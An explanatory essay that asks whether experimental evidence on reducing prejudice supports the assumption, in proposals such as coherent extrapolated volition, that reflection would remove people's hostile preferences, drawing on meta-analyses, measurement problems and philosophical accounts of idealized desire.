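# Does the evidence on prejudice reduction support reflective value extrapolation for AI?

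## Prejudice, hostile preferences and how change is measured

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims that people want them to. What people want today rests partly on ignorance and haste, so some researchers have proposed that a powerful system should instead pursue what people would want if they were better informed, thought better and had reflected for longer. Working this out is called value extrapolation, and its best-known form is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004.

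Some people today want others to do badly because of the group they belong to. Proposals for reflective value extrapolation tend to assume, openly or tacitly, that reflection would remove most of these preferences. Nobody can run the idealized reflection to check, but psychologists have spent about seventy years trying to reduce hatred in actual people by bringing them together, correcting their beliefs, or asking them to imagine another person's life or examine their own values. How relevant their results are to this assumption depends first on what they measured.

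### Prejudice and hostile preference

*Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2021), a review of 418 experiments, defines prejudice as "animus, or negative bias, toward social groups and their putative members". These groups are usually outgroups, meaning groups that a person does not belong to and sees as "them". A hostile preference is narrower than prejudice. It is a desire that members of an outgroup fare badly, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

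Ruth, Martin and Dale are hypothetical residents of a town where refugees have settled, and all three are prejudiced against the refugees. Ruth feels cold towards them and avoids them, but she has no hostile preference because she wishes them no harm. Martin has a hostile preference: he wants the town to turn them away because he wrongly believes they commit most of the local burglaries. Since his aim is to reduce burglary, accurate crime figures might be enough to end that preference, unless the belief is only an excuse for a dislike he already had. Dale wants the refugees to suffer, and his wish does not depend on any belief about burglary that could be corrected.

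An experiment that makes people such as Ruth a little warmer is therefore weak evidence about people such as Dale. Most of the research also involves people who are easy to recruit. Nearly two-thirds of the studies that Paluck and colleagues reviewed tried to change the prejudices of college students, and only 5.5% worked with adult members of the wider community.

### What the measures capture

About two-thirds of the outcomes in the review are survey measures of attitudes or beliefs. The simplest is the feeling thermometer, on which a person rates a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). An attitude scale averages a person's responses to a set of statements, for instance about having a refugee as a neighbour. Both measures are cheap and easy to repeat months later. But Ruth, Martin and Dale might all choose 20 on the thermometer, which would not distinguish between them, and anyone ashamed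 of disliking refugees can hide it by choosing 50.

That kind of concealment seems to matter. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis of 122 research reports, found an average correlation of 0.36 between self-reports and measures of behaviour, judgment or bodily response, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Self-reports predicted less well on socially sensitive topics. The list experiment is a partial remedy, and EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* includes it among the standard tools for measuring sensitive attitudes. Researchers give half the sample a list of innocuous statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, then ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view, without anyone having to admit to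 it.

The Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues introduced in 1998, measures response times instead of asking people about their attitudes. Ratliff and Smith (2024) describe the version about age in *The Implicit Association Test*. Participants sort faces and words as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, old faces share a key with positive words, and young faces share the other key with negative words. Then the pairings switch. The score is the standardized difference in average response time between the two rounds, so a person who sorts faster when young faces share a key with positive words gets a score favouring the young.

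The scores are noisy. Greenwald and Lai (2020) report in *Implicit Social Cognition* that the parts of a single sitting agree well with one another (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the same person's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.50. They consider that good enough for studying groups but not for diagnosing an individual. People can also fake a result by slowing down in one round, although few think of it unprompted. Ratliff and Smith warn that scores tend to move towards zero at a second sitting even when nothing has happened in between, which matters for any study of change. For example, a trainer who tests staff before and after a workshop, with no comparison group, will probably see an improvement whether or not the workshop worked.

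Researchers also disagree about what the scores mean. The 2009 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.27 between the scores and behaviour or similar outcomes. Replication Index's critical post *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) argues that the scores add almost nothing to what self-reports predict. Ratliff and Smith defend the test but allow that a score may reflect a person's surroundings more than any settled attitude. The most relevant evidence here comes from Paluck and colleagues, who found 34 studies that measured both implicit and explicit prejudice. The effects on the two were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). A better score on the test is therefore weak evidence that someone's considered attitude has changed, and even weaker evidence of what that person wants.

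Economists prefer to measure prejudice through choices with real stakes, which discourage empty politeness. In a dictator game, a participant receives a sum of money and decides how much to give away, and a researcher can compare gifts to insiders with gifts to outsiders. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025), a meta-analysis of experiments that brought members of different groups together, found that effects were almost a tenth of a standard deviation smaller on incentivized outcomes than on other outcomes. Paluck and colleagues had noticed the opposite in several field experiments, where behaviour improved but attitudes did not change, so it is not settled which kind of measure overstates an intervention's effect. Gifts in the dictator game also cannot go below zero, so a gift of nothing does not distinguish selfishness from hostility. Ruth may give a refugee nothing because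 she would rather keep the money, while Dale may give nothing because he wants refugees to go hungry.

The last option is to observe what people do when they are not thinking about a study, such as whom employees volunteer to mentor or whether a man who posts racist slurs keeps posting them. This evidence is the most convincing but also the rarest, making up 7% of outcomes in the review. It too fails to establish motives, since people may treat an outgroup decently for fear of a reprimand. Paluck and colleagues sort outcomes into seven categories, and none of these is a wish that the group fare badly, although a particular scale may contain an item close to it. Researchers therefore nearly always have to infer hostile preferences from something else.

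### Answers that please the experimenter

A participant who guesses the purpose of a study may give answers that confirm the hypothesis, a bias called an experimenter demand effect. It differs from social desirability bias, the tendency to give respectable answers whatever the researcher expects, but in studies of prejudice reduction both usually lead participants to report less prejudice. Paluck and colleagues worry in particular about experiments in which researchers tell participants to imagine a pleasant meeting with an outgroup member and then immediately ask how they feel about the group.

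Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for the problem by repeating five well-known political science experiments online with more than 12,000 people and telling a random subset what the researchers hoped to find. On average this made no difference, even when they paid participants to go along with the hypothesis. One less reassuring explanation, which the blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) attributes to a researcher named Sood, is that many online participants do not read closely enough to notice what the researchers want.

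Other tests have found demand effects. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately signalled what they wanted in 11 classic tasks and found bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues and reports an average shift of 0.21 towards the hypothesis, but the expected range for a new study runs from 0.89 towards it to 0.46 away from it. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence and judge that these effects probably have a limited impact.

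Explicit hints are stronger than anything most participants get, so these figures probably overstate the usual bias. But the effects under study are often just as small. The reassuring online results also apply poorly to face-to-face programmes because, as Mummolo and Peterson themselves point out, the classic source of demand effects is personal contact with the researcher.

### Experiments and effect sizes

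People who have friends in an outgroup tend to like the group better, but perhaps they made those friends because they already liked the group. A randomized experiment removes that ambiguity. Researchers choose at random who receives an intervention, so the two groups start out alike on average, and they attribute any later difference to the intervention. This inference is weaker if participants drop out, especially if the most irritated ones leave the treatment group, a problem Paluck and colleagues encountered repeatedly.

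Studies use different scales, so researchers express effects in standard deviations (σ), which measure how much an outcome typically varies among people. In 2016, ratings of Black people on the American National Election Studies thermometer had a standard deviation of 21.2 points. The average effect across all the experiments in the review was 0.36σ, which would move somebody on that thermometer from 40 to about 48.

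For a yes/no outcome, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who say yes. At 50% it is 0.5. Lowe's average effect for contact alone, without added components such as training, is 0.08σ. An effect of that size would raise the share who would accept a refugee as a neighbour from 50% to about 54% (0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04). For rarer answers, the same effect in σ means a change in fewer people. If 5% endorse violence against a group, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and a reduction of 0.08σ would bring the share down to a little over 3%.

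Researchers also cannot tell from an average alone how many people changed. An average rise of 4 points on the thermometer could mean that everybody warmed by 4 points, or that one person in ten warmed by 40 and the rest did not change. If the people who did not change are the ones like Dale, all the hostile preferences remain.

### Publication bias and preregistration

A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate, normally giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can be distorted by publication bias, which arises because journals favor clear positive results and researchers often do not write up the others. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if failures go unpublished, the small studies that are published will show suspiciously large effects. Paluck and colleagues sorted their studies by the number of people who received the intervention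 and found that the smaller studies did show larger effects. The last column below converts their averages to thermometer points, using the same spread of 21.2.

| People in the treatment group | Average effect | Thermometer points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 0.61σ | 13 |
| 26 to 34 | 0.42σ | 9 |
| 35 to 48 | 0.37σ | 8 |
| 49 to 77 | 0.34σ | 7 |
| 78 or more | 0.19σ | 4 |

Extending the trend to a hypothetical study large enough to have no sampling error gives a predicted effect close to zero. This is a rather extreme extrapolation, but it is a good reason to discount any small study with an encouraging result.

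The main defence against selective reporting is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their outcomes and analysis before they know the results. This makes it harder to leave a failed study unpublished, or to measure six outcomes and report only the one that worked. Only 8% of the experiments in the review had preregistration, open data or both. Lowe searched the registries for contact experiments, traced results for 41 of the 53 that qualified, and counted only the outcomes the researchers had preregistered as primary. The choice of outcomes alone makes a difference. For 13 experiments also covered by Gwen-Jirō Clochard's earlier meta-analysis, Lowe's method gives an average effect of 0.04σ, compared with Clochard's 0.12σ.

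The newest estimates show the same gap. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, finds an average effect of 0.29σ across 61 papers on in-person contact and 0.15σ among the registered ones. The overall average stays above zero after corrections for publication bias, so the bias inflates these effects but doesn't fully account for them.

### Durability and generalization

Durability is how much of an effect remains at a later measurement, and it means little unless the researchers state the delay. A change that disappears by the evening is closer to a mood than to a revised value. Three-quarters of the experiments in the review tested "light touch" interventions, which are cheap and generally take less than ten minutes. Only 8% of those experiments measured any outcome a day or more later, and 1% a month later. Longer tracking can show that an early effect did not last. In a 2017 experiment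 that Paluck and colleagues describe, Kevin Munger used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke men who harassed others with a racist slur. Rebukes from accounts that appeared to belong to white users with many followers reduced the harassment at first, but the reduction shrank over the next two months, and some of the men became worse.

A change generalizes when it spreads from the individuals a person has met to their whole group. Martin may come to like the refugee who repairs his car and still want other refugees gone. Lowe suggests testing how far the goodwill extends by having participants play the same game with a teammate, then with an outgroup member from the same village, then with one from another country.

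Lowe also raises the question of why it stops. Martin might be reasoning well, since one decent mechanic is weak evidence about thousands of strangers. Or he might be reasoning badly, by treating the mechanic and any other decent refugee he meets as an exception. Better thinking would correct that mistake, but if Martin is already reasoning well, he would need more evidence about refugees, not more reflection on the evidence he has.

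## What proposals for extrapolating values assume about hatred

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes what people ask for from what they want. It introduces the distinction with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky therefore says that Fred's volition is for box B, even though he has never asked for it. CEV applies the same reasoning to humanity, and the AI would act where people's predicted wishes agreed.

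A person's predicted wishes may be very different from their present ones, and Yudkowsky calls this difference "distance". The distance is short if the person would readily agree once somebody explained the result, medium if they would first need a lot of education and argument, and long if they would find the result incomprehensible. Giving up a hostile preference would probably be a short distance for Martin, who is wrong about the burglaries, and a much longer one for Dale, who simply wants refugees to suffer.

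### The four clauses

Yudkowsky describes the better conditions in four clauses. They are specific enough to show what each might do to a hostile preference, although he calls the wording poetic and none of them is a procedure a programmer could implement.

In the first clause, people "knew more", as in the diamond example. Knowing more would remove hostility that rests on a factual mistake, such as Martin's, but not Dale's. If refugees really did commit most of the burglaries, though, a better-informed Martin would be surer of his view. Some people also refuse even to consider that they might be wrong, yet would be indignant if they turned out to be. Yudkowsky calls such a self-contradictory volition muddled, and he would give it less weight when combining everyone's wishes.

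The second clause, "thought faster", also covers thinking better. Yudkowsky's example is somebody who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would still want the banana but would see how to get it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Similarly, Martin might think of better locks, but Dale might think of more efficient ways to make refugees miserable. Extra thought changes an aim only if the person comes across an argument against it and finds it persuasive. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example of somebody who wants revenge on the Capulet family. A long talk about what revenge does to civilizations in the long run might change their mind if they care more about civilization than about the Capulets.

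The third clause of Yudkowsky's proposal makes people more like the people they wish they were. Of the clauses, it addresses hatred most directly, because it can remove a wish that involves no factual error or bad plan. But it changes only traits that the person disapproves of, and people sometimes disapprove of their good traits too. A militia recruit might flinch when his unit beats prisoners and be ashamed of flinching. If he wishes he felt no pity, the clause would reduce his pity.

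The last of the four clauses, that people would have "grown up farther together", is the closest to intergroup contact. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate someone making decisions alone in a padded cell, because people change by dealing with one another, and he hopes to capture the social forces that make them nicer. But people also learn hatred from one another. Yudkowsky's answer is that the extrapolation could leave out influences that people would not want it to count, such as trash-talk television. He adds that a person's volition should include only the desires they would want it to include. Both conditions depend on what people wish, and Dale may well want his hatred of refugees included.

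### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to kill a man named Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Yudkowsky then supposes that an observer could look inside Fred's mind. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The observer predicts that this hope will deepen over the years, even after Fred realizes that celestial beings are a myth. The observer also finds that Fred decided to kill Steve because he hates him, and that everything he says about protecting others is rationalization. The observer predicts that if Fred's hatred diminished, he would repudiate the killing and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, and he calls this a medium-distance extrapolation.

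That seems right for Yudkowsky's Fred, who disapproves of his own hatred. Suppose instead that Steve killed Fred's brother, and that Fred considers it his duty to hate Steve and would despise himself for forgiving him. The observer would then find no wish to stop hating. It could still work out what Fred would want if he hated Steve less, and the answer would be the same as before, because almost anyone who stops hating a man also stops wanting what they wanted out of hatred. But Fred hasn't authorized that calculation, and he might equally authorize one in which his hatred never fades.

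Hatred of an outgroup may resemble the altered case more often than the original one. Fred's hatred is personal, and his own moral beliefs condemn it, but someone who hates an outgroup may have neighbours who share the feeling and a doctrine that justifies it. We need empirical evidence, rather than a made-up example, to know how many such people privately wish they could stop.

Arbital has a milder example with the same structure, in which a person campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they are doing it out of the goodness of their heart. If they could see a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. They would change their mind because this would embarrass them, whereas Dale could read his own printout and learn nothing new. The page lists greater self-knowledge, with some added self-control, as one of three main directions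 of extrapolation, and concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. The part that disapproves of hatred wins in the original Fred, but in the militia recruit it would be the part that disapproves of pity.

### Yudkowsky's doubts

Yudkowsky thought that extrapolation would seek out what is good in human nature, but added, "I'm not sure about this part." He did not offer the story of Fred and Steve as a promise that reflection dissolves hatred.

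His optimism comes partly from history. He believes that morality has improved greatly over the last few thousand years, points out that segregated buses are within living memory, and wants the AI to extrapolate that growth further. He also observes that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled at the interracial marriages of 2000, so people can come to endorse what their predecessors found disgusting. His optimism also comes from his impression that most people yearn to be better than they are, though he calls this impression "worthless reasoning" because history books seldom record what ordinary people think.

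Yudkowsky then asks what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, or would become nice under extrapolation. That would be enough to account for all the famous acts of kindness. Ordinary selfishness would keep the other 80% from voting to make themselves miserable. But they might vote to let anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The 80% would lose nothing under this rule, so it would pass despite the objections of the 20%. The majority might also take away the minority's vote, or make sure that the minority grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this outcome "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

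The 80% in this scenario are indifferent to beings who have no vote, but they need not hate anyone. Their indifference allows anyone who does want to cause suffering to do so. Ruth, who feels cold towards the refugees but wishes them no harm, could vote for such a rule. If it passed, one person like Dale with enough computing power could do terrible things. A process of reflection could therefore remove hatred from nearly everyone and still end badly if it did not also make people care about strangers.

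Yudkowsky rejects the idea of extrapolating people's compassion and leaving out their hatred. He argues that the judgment that compassion is good and hatred is bad comes from human minds, so an extrapolation that includes people's wish to be better already takes it into account. A filter would also add complexity and room for error, and it might exclude something that made more sense than the programmers realized. In his view, if programmers are going to adjust the process until it gives the result they consider right, they may as well abandon it.

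He does allow them to switch it off, or to appoint someone who can inspect the result and switch it off. They could then try again from a different starting point, such as an idealized human with a push towards altruism, though he would be suspicious of a team that needed more than about three attempts. So he excludes a filter from the first attempt but accepts something similar as a fallback.

This is little comfort to anyone worried about hatred. A filter is unnecessary if most people wish to be rid of hatred, but if they don't, the first attempt lets it through, and the only protection is that somebody notices in time. Yudkowsky knows this and accepts the risk mainly for reasons of fairness.

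### The al-Qaeda programmers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers built a powerful AI. His first answer was that they would fail as other careless teams would, and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. For a more interesting answer, he imagined programmers good enough to succeed. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men, but they are also cautious and fear that some error they cannot see will ruin the future of Islam.

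One proposal includes a thought experiment in which an atheist American Jew is building such a system, and Muslims must advise him so that even he does not ruin Islam's future. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless because he would ignore them. Their advice must be general enough to correct deep errors, and the best way to persuade him would be to point out that he would want them to follow it too if they were building the system.

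Yudkowsky imagines receiving advice from Muslims on extrapolating values. He thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, but to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more, thought faster and met the rest of the four clauses. They would also tell him to include the whole world, since they could not get him to include only Muslims. Because only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would want him to extrapolate quite far, until they expected everybody to have seen the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky says he follows this advice himself.

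The exercise is meant to find starting rules that rival developers would have no reason to fight over. This aim also explains why he dislikes filters. If programmers in California may remove hatred from the extrapolation, they have little basis for objecting when al-Qaeda's programmers remove unbelief.

But the agreement is not evidence of what the procedure would do to hatred. The terrorists accept it because they expect it to vindicate them, while Yudkowsky hopes it would correct them, and they can't both be right. He has also given the terrorists the self-doubt that makes the procedure attractive. Someone who hates without doubt would have no reason to wonder what advice to give an enemy, or to take that advice himself.

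### Extrapolation in later proposals

Yudkowsky is more cautious about when to use CEV in the Arbital version, which he was still amending in 2023. He writes that a project's first advanced AI should probably stick to limited tasks, and that CEV might be a suitable target for the second. He also thinks it unlikely that all humans implicitly have the same moral questions in mind, so he allows for people whose extrapolated wishes still conflict.

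The 20% worry has become harsher. Now 90% of people are selfish at heart, and any reasonable extrapolation would lead them to endorse a world in which they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. The page suggests a procedure for this case:

1. Extrapolate everyone's wishes.
2. Extrapolate the wishes of those who contributed to the project, and let these approve or reject the first result as a whole, without amending it.
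3. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again, but discard any part that would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power.
4. Put the new result to the same vote, and shut down safely if it fails.

This filter is part of the plan from the start, unlike the fallbacks Yudkowsky listed in 2004 in case CEV went wrong. It targets lack of concern for others, which is not quite the same as hatred. It clearly excludes someone who would disregard everybody else, but it is less clear whether it excludes Dale if he cares about everyone except refugees.

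*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, treats CEV as a forerunner of its own goal, AI that helps people flourish, but does not assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint to extrapolate. It proposes that individuals and communities choose what their systems aim at, and it distinguishes between a user who authorizes a system to help him live up to his deeper goals and a company that imposes those goals on him. This would suit the original Fred, who could ask for help with his hatred, but the Fred who is avenging his brother would not ask. The proposal also requires systems to remain safe, so he could not simply order a killing, but it does not depend on his hatred going away.

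OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is a sharper contrast. The October 2026 revision has five core values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. The company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

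The Spec does contain a small amount of extrapolation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model should consider how the user would respond to more information or time, and it can raise these points with them, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The passage also warns against models that privately decide what a future society should choose, which comes uncomfortably close to describing CEV. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, contrasts the Spec's principles and rules with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue.

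Under CEV, Fred counts as not wanting to kill Steve because the prediction is that he would repudiate the killing. A model that followed the Spec might warn Fred that he would regret it. If he insisted, the model would still refuse, because OpenAI's account of minimizing harm includes firm safety boundaries, and it would not need a theory of what a wiser Fred would want. Yudkowsky similarly says in an aside that he would not murder Steve whatever Fred's volition turned out to be, because he has ethics of his own.

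A system with limits of this kind can tolerate a good deal of hatred among its users, but somebody has to set those limits, in this case the developer. CEV was an attempt to avoid giving programmers that kind of authority over everyone else, so it depends much more on what reflection does to hatred.

### Three claims of different strength

The strongest claim is that reflection removes all hostile preferences. Yudkowsky does not make this claim, and it would be very hard to defend, because one person whose hatred survived reflection would refute it. The Fred who hates out of duty to his brother is plausibly such a person, and among about eight billion people there would probably be others.

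It is more plausible that reflection removes most hostile preferences. Yudkowsky's guess that most people yearn to be better somewhat supports this, although a person can want to be braver or more devout without wanting to hate less. Even then, many hostile preferences could remain. If 5% of eight billion people have one and reflection removes 95% of these, twenty million of the original 400 million people would still have one. Reflection would correct mistakes like Martin's more easily than it would change Dale's wish, so the remaining hatred would mostly be hatred for its own sake.

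The third claim is that the surviving hostile preferences are too scattered to influence the outcome. Yudkowsky argues that the wishes of groups that hate each other cancel out, such as Israelis and Palestinians, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. He says the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up like the photons in a laser.

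This works reasonably well for rivals of similar size, but much less well for a small group with many enemies. If several large groups despise the same minority, their wishes add up, and the minority's resentment is far too small to cancel them. The minority would have to rely on people who object to the persecution without hating anyone, and on a rule for combining wishes that makes it easier to block an outcome than to cause it. Yudkowsky favours such a rule in parts of the essay, though he is unsure whether to build it in from the start.

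How common hostile preferences are doesn't determine whether they are scattered across different targets. All of the twenty million might hate the same group. Hostile people may not even need a shared target to control the outcome. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's argument that, under one bargaining scheme, if 1% of people wanted hell for everyone else, they could take control of the entire future. Experiments on reducing prejudice are therefore most relevant to whether reflection would remove most hostile preferences. Whether the rest would be scattered depends on how many people hate the same groups and how strongly, which surveys can measure.

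## Philosophical arguments on whether hatred survives reflection

Philosophers were asking what people would want under better conditions long before Yudkowsky applied the question to AI. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. Most philosophers who took it up wanted to explain what is good for a person, not to show that reflection makes people kinder, but their accounts have implications for hatred.

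### Brandt's therapy and Railton's advisor

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt gave an unusually detailed account of how reflection might remove a desire. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they could affect the desire. Nobody praises or scolds the person, so any change comes from the facts. Brandt listed several ways desires go wrong, including generalizing from untypical examples.

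Suppose Ruth's coldness towards the refugees began when two of them shouted at her outside the station, and the other 600 in the town are as polite as anyone else. She may already know this and still feel cold, because she remembers the shouting whenever she sees a refugee. In cognitive psychotherapy, she would picture the polite refugees each time she felt the coldness. Brandt thought people acquire many dislikes by association, so enough repetition should weaken this one.

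Whether hatred would fade under reflection is a question for psychology. Brandt accepted that some desires might not fade, and on his definition a dislike that survives the whole process is rational, however it began. Picturing the facts vividly can also strengthen hatred. A man whose parents were murdered by members of an outgroup would have to picture the murder as well as the many members who had nothing to do with it, and nobody can say in advance which would affect him more.

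Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them, which philosophers call an ideal advisor, would want them to want in their actual position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realizing that he is dehydrated. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, which are easier to digest. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, quotes Railton's reason for starting from the person's own desires, which is that a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if it could fail to engage them even when they were rational and aware.

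An ideal advisor might tell someone to give up a grudge because it keeps him awake and has driven away friends. The advisor only needs to see accurately how the hatred harms him, and need not learn anything that makes the hated people look better. But the advisor considers only the hater's interests. If Dale sleeps well, and hating refugees gives him pleasure and a circle of like-minded friends, a fully informed Dale could advise him to keep hating them.

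Michael Smith and some Kantian philosophers go further and expect the desires of ideally rational people to converge, so that everyone would have decisive reason to be moral. Dale's wish would then involve an error that better thinking would expose, even if nobody told him that cruelty is wrong. Sobel finds this unlikely. He writes that immorality "seems mean and selfish", which need not make it self-contradictory. He adds that it would be just as surprising if everyone who made something ugly had to be making a logical mistake.

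### The ideally coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer and whose aims and beliefs are perfectly consistent. He chooses torture because he knows exactly how it feels to the victim. More information would only make him better at it, and he has no wish to be different. Sharon Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics", and in a 2009 paper she accepts that they make no mistake by their own standards, although other people would still have good reason to stop them.

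Accounts based on a person's own desires can't easily exclude Caligula. Sobel explains that they need a "procedural" idealization, such as making preferences consistent or forecasts accurate, which should not directly rule out wanting any particular thing. A "substantive" idealization, which requires people to want what is worth wanting, would exclude him. So would John Harsanyi's proposal to ignore antisocial preferences. But somebody first has to decide what is worth wanting, or which preferences are antisocial, and CEV was supposed to avoid leaving that decision to programmers.

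Gibbard's Caligula is weak evidence about how real people would change on reflection, though. Gibbard gave him a single aim, whereas an actual sadist probably also wants friends, a good reputation and children who don't fear him. These wants conflict with the cruelty, and making them all consistent might mean giving the cruelty up. The example refutes the claim that reflection must remove hatred from every possible mind, but it doesn't show how many people would keep their hatred.

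### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is valuable should want to correct them. In his analogy, as Sobel describes it, changing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time whatever the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealize desires because actual desires give implausible answers, which suggests that they already have some other standard for what is good.

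This applies fairly strongly to hatred. People who favour value extrapolation because they expect it to remove hatred have already decided that hatred is bad. They could defend that judgment directly, without extrapolation.

Sobel replies that correcting a desire makes it a desire for the thing as it really is. Ice cream testers cleanse their palates so that they taste the flavour itself and not leftover toothpaste, and they can do this without knowing which flavour should win. Similarly, Martin wants to keep out refugees as he falsely imagines them, and in one good sense he doesn't want to keep out the actual ones. Enoch rejects this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

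Even if Sobel is right, his defence does not help with Dale, who has an accurate picture of the suffering he wants. It justifies giving people better information, but not removing a desire for something they already understand accurately. Yudkowsky's third clause, under which people become more like the people they wish they were, would need a separate justification.

Some philosophers who are attracted to idealized values worry that the result depends on which idealization we choose. For example, a militia veteran might begin his reflection by spending a year with the families of people his unit killed, or with the families of comrades he lost. He would know the same facts by the end either way, but what he heard first might shape how he understood the rest, so he could finish with different values. We would need a reason to treat one set of values as the ideal one.

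Both versions know all the facts, so the facts don't provide that reason. We could let the veteran choose how to reflect, but he might choose a method that stops before it threatens his beliefs. It is also unclear why his preference about methods should outrank his hatred, when both are just things he wants. Or we could ask what he would choose after reflecting, but each version might well approve of the method that produced him, just as people indoctrinated by a militia are often grateful to it.

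The choice of method would matter much less if nearly every sensible method gave the same result. Perhaps the veteran would come to regret the killings almost regardless of what he heard first, and we could reasonably ignore a few odd exceptions. But this is a prediction about people, and it does not follow from the concept of reflection.

### Five parts of hostility

Brandt's method is most promising for people like Martin, while Gibbard's Caligula is an extreme version of Dale. Brandt and Gibbard can both be right, because hostility has several parts and one person may have more than one of them.

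| Part of the hostility | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rests on a false belief | Martin blames the refugees for burglaries | Accurate information, brought to mind vividly enough |
| Serves another aim | Nora, a councillor, attacks the refugees because it wins votes | An easier way to win votes, or no longer needing them |
| Disowned by its holder | Yudkowsky's original Fred hates Steve but hopes to hate nobody | Making him more like the person he wishes he were |
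| Endorsed by its holder | A Fred who is avenging his brother considers it his duty to hate Steve | An argument against the duty, if he finds it persuasive |
| Wanted for its own sake | Dale wants the refugees to suffer | Perhaps a conflict with something he wants more |

Full information would not remove Nora's hostility, because she is right that attacking refugees wins votes. By thinking more clearly, she might come up with a better campaign or a nastier speech. A change in her circumstances, such as a safe seat, would reliably help. Brandt and Railton idealize the person and mostly leave the circumstances unchanged, so neither account helps much here.

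The effect of reflection is hardest to predict when a person endorses his own hostility. An avenger's sense of duty might depend on beliefs about honour or God that would not survive scrutiny, and then he would eventually lose it as he learned more. But it might be one of his basic values, and then he would use it to judge his other wishes, including any pity he feels for his enemy.

Economists make a similar distinction about discrimination. Gary Becker's 1957 theory of taste-based discrimination describes people who will give up money to avoid dealing with a group they dislike. In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow analysed in the early 1970s, people treat members of a group differently because they judge individuals by the group's average. That judgment may be accurate or mistaken.

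Suppose a landlord loses £5,000 whenever a tenant stops paying. This happens with 4% of local tenants each year, an expected loss of £200 per tenancy. She believes the rate among refugees is 10%, an expected loss of £500, so she charges refugees £300 a year more. The true rate is 6%, which would justify only £100 more. She charges refugees another £240 because she dislikes having them in her building.

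| Reason for the extra rent | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief about missed payments | £200 | £0 |
| Actual difference in missed payments | £100 | £100 |
| Dislike | £240 | £240 |
| Total | £540 | £340 |

Telling the landlord the true rate of missed payments cuts the extra rent she charges by 37%, which would be an impressive result for an experiment. But it doesn't change her dislike, and more information about missed payments wouldn't remove the £100 that she charges because of a true belief. The council could remove that £100 by insuring her against unpaid rent.

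Even the £240 doesn't reflect a wish that refugees fare badly. She doesn't want them near her, but she will put up with them for a price. Dale, by contrast, might pay £240 to have a refugee evicted from somebody else's building. He isn't a landlord, so an experiment that measures only rents would miss that wish.

### Would a dictator's reflection go well?

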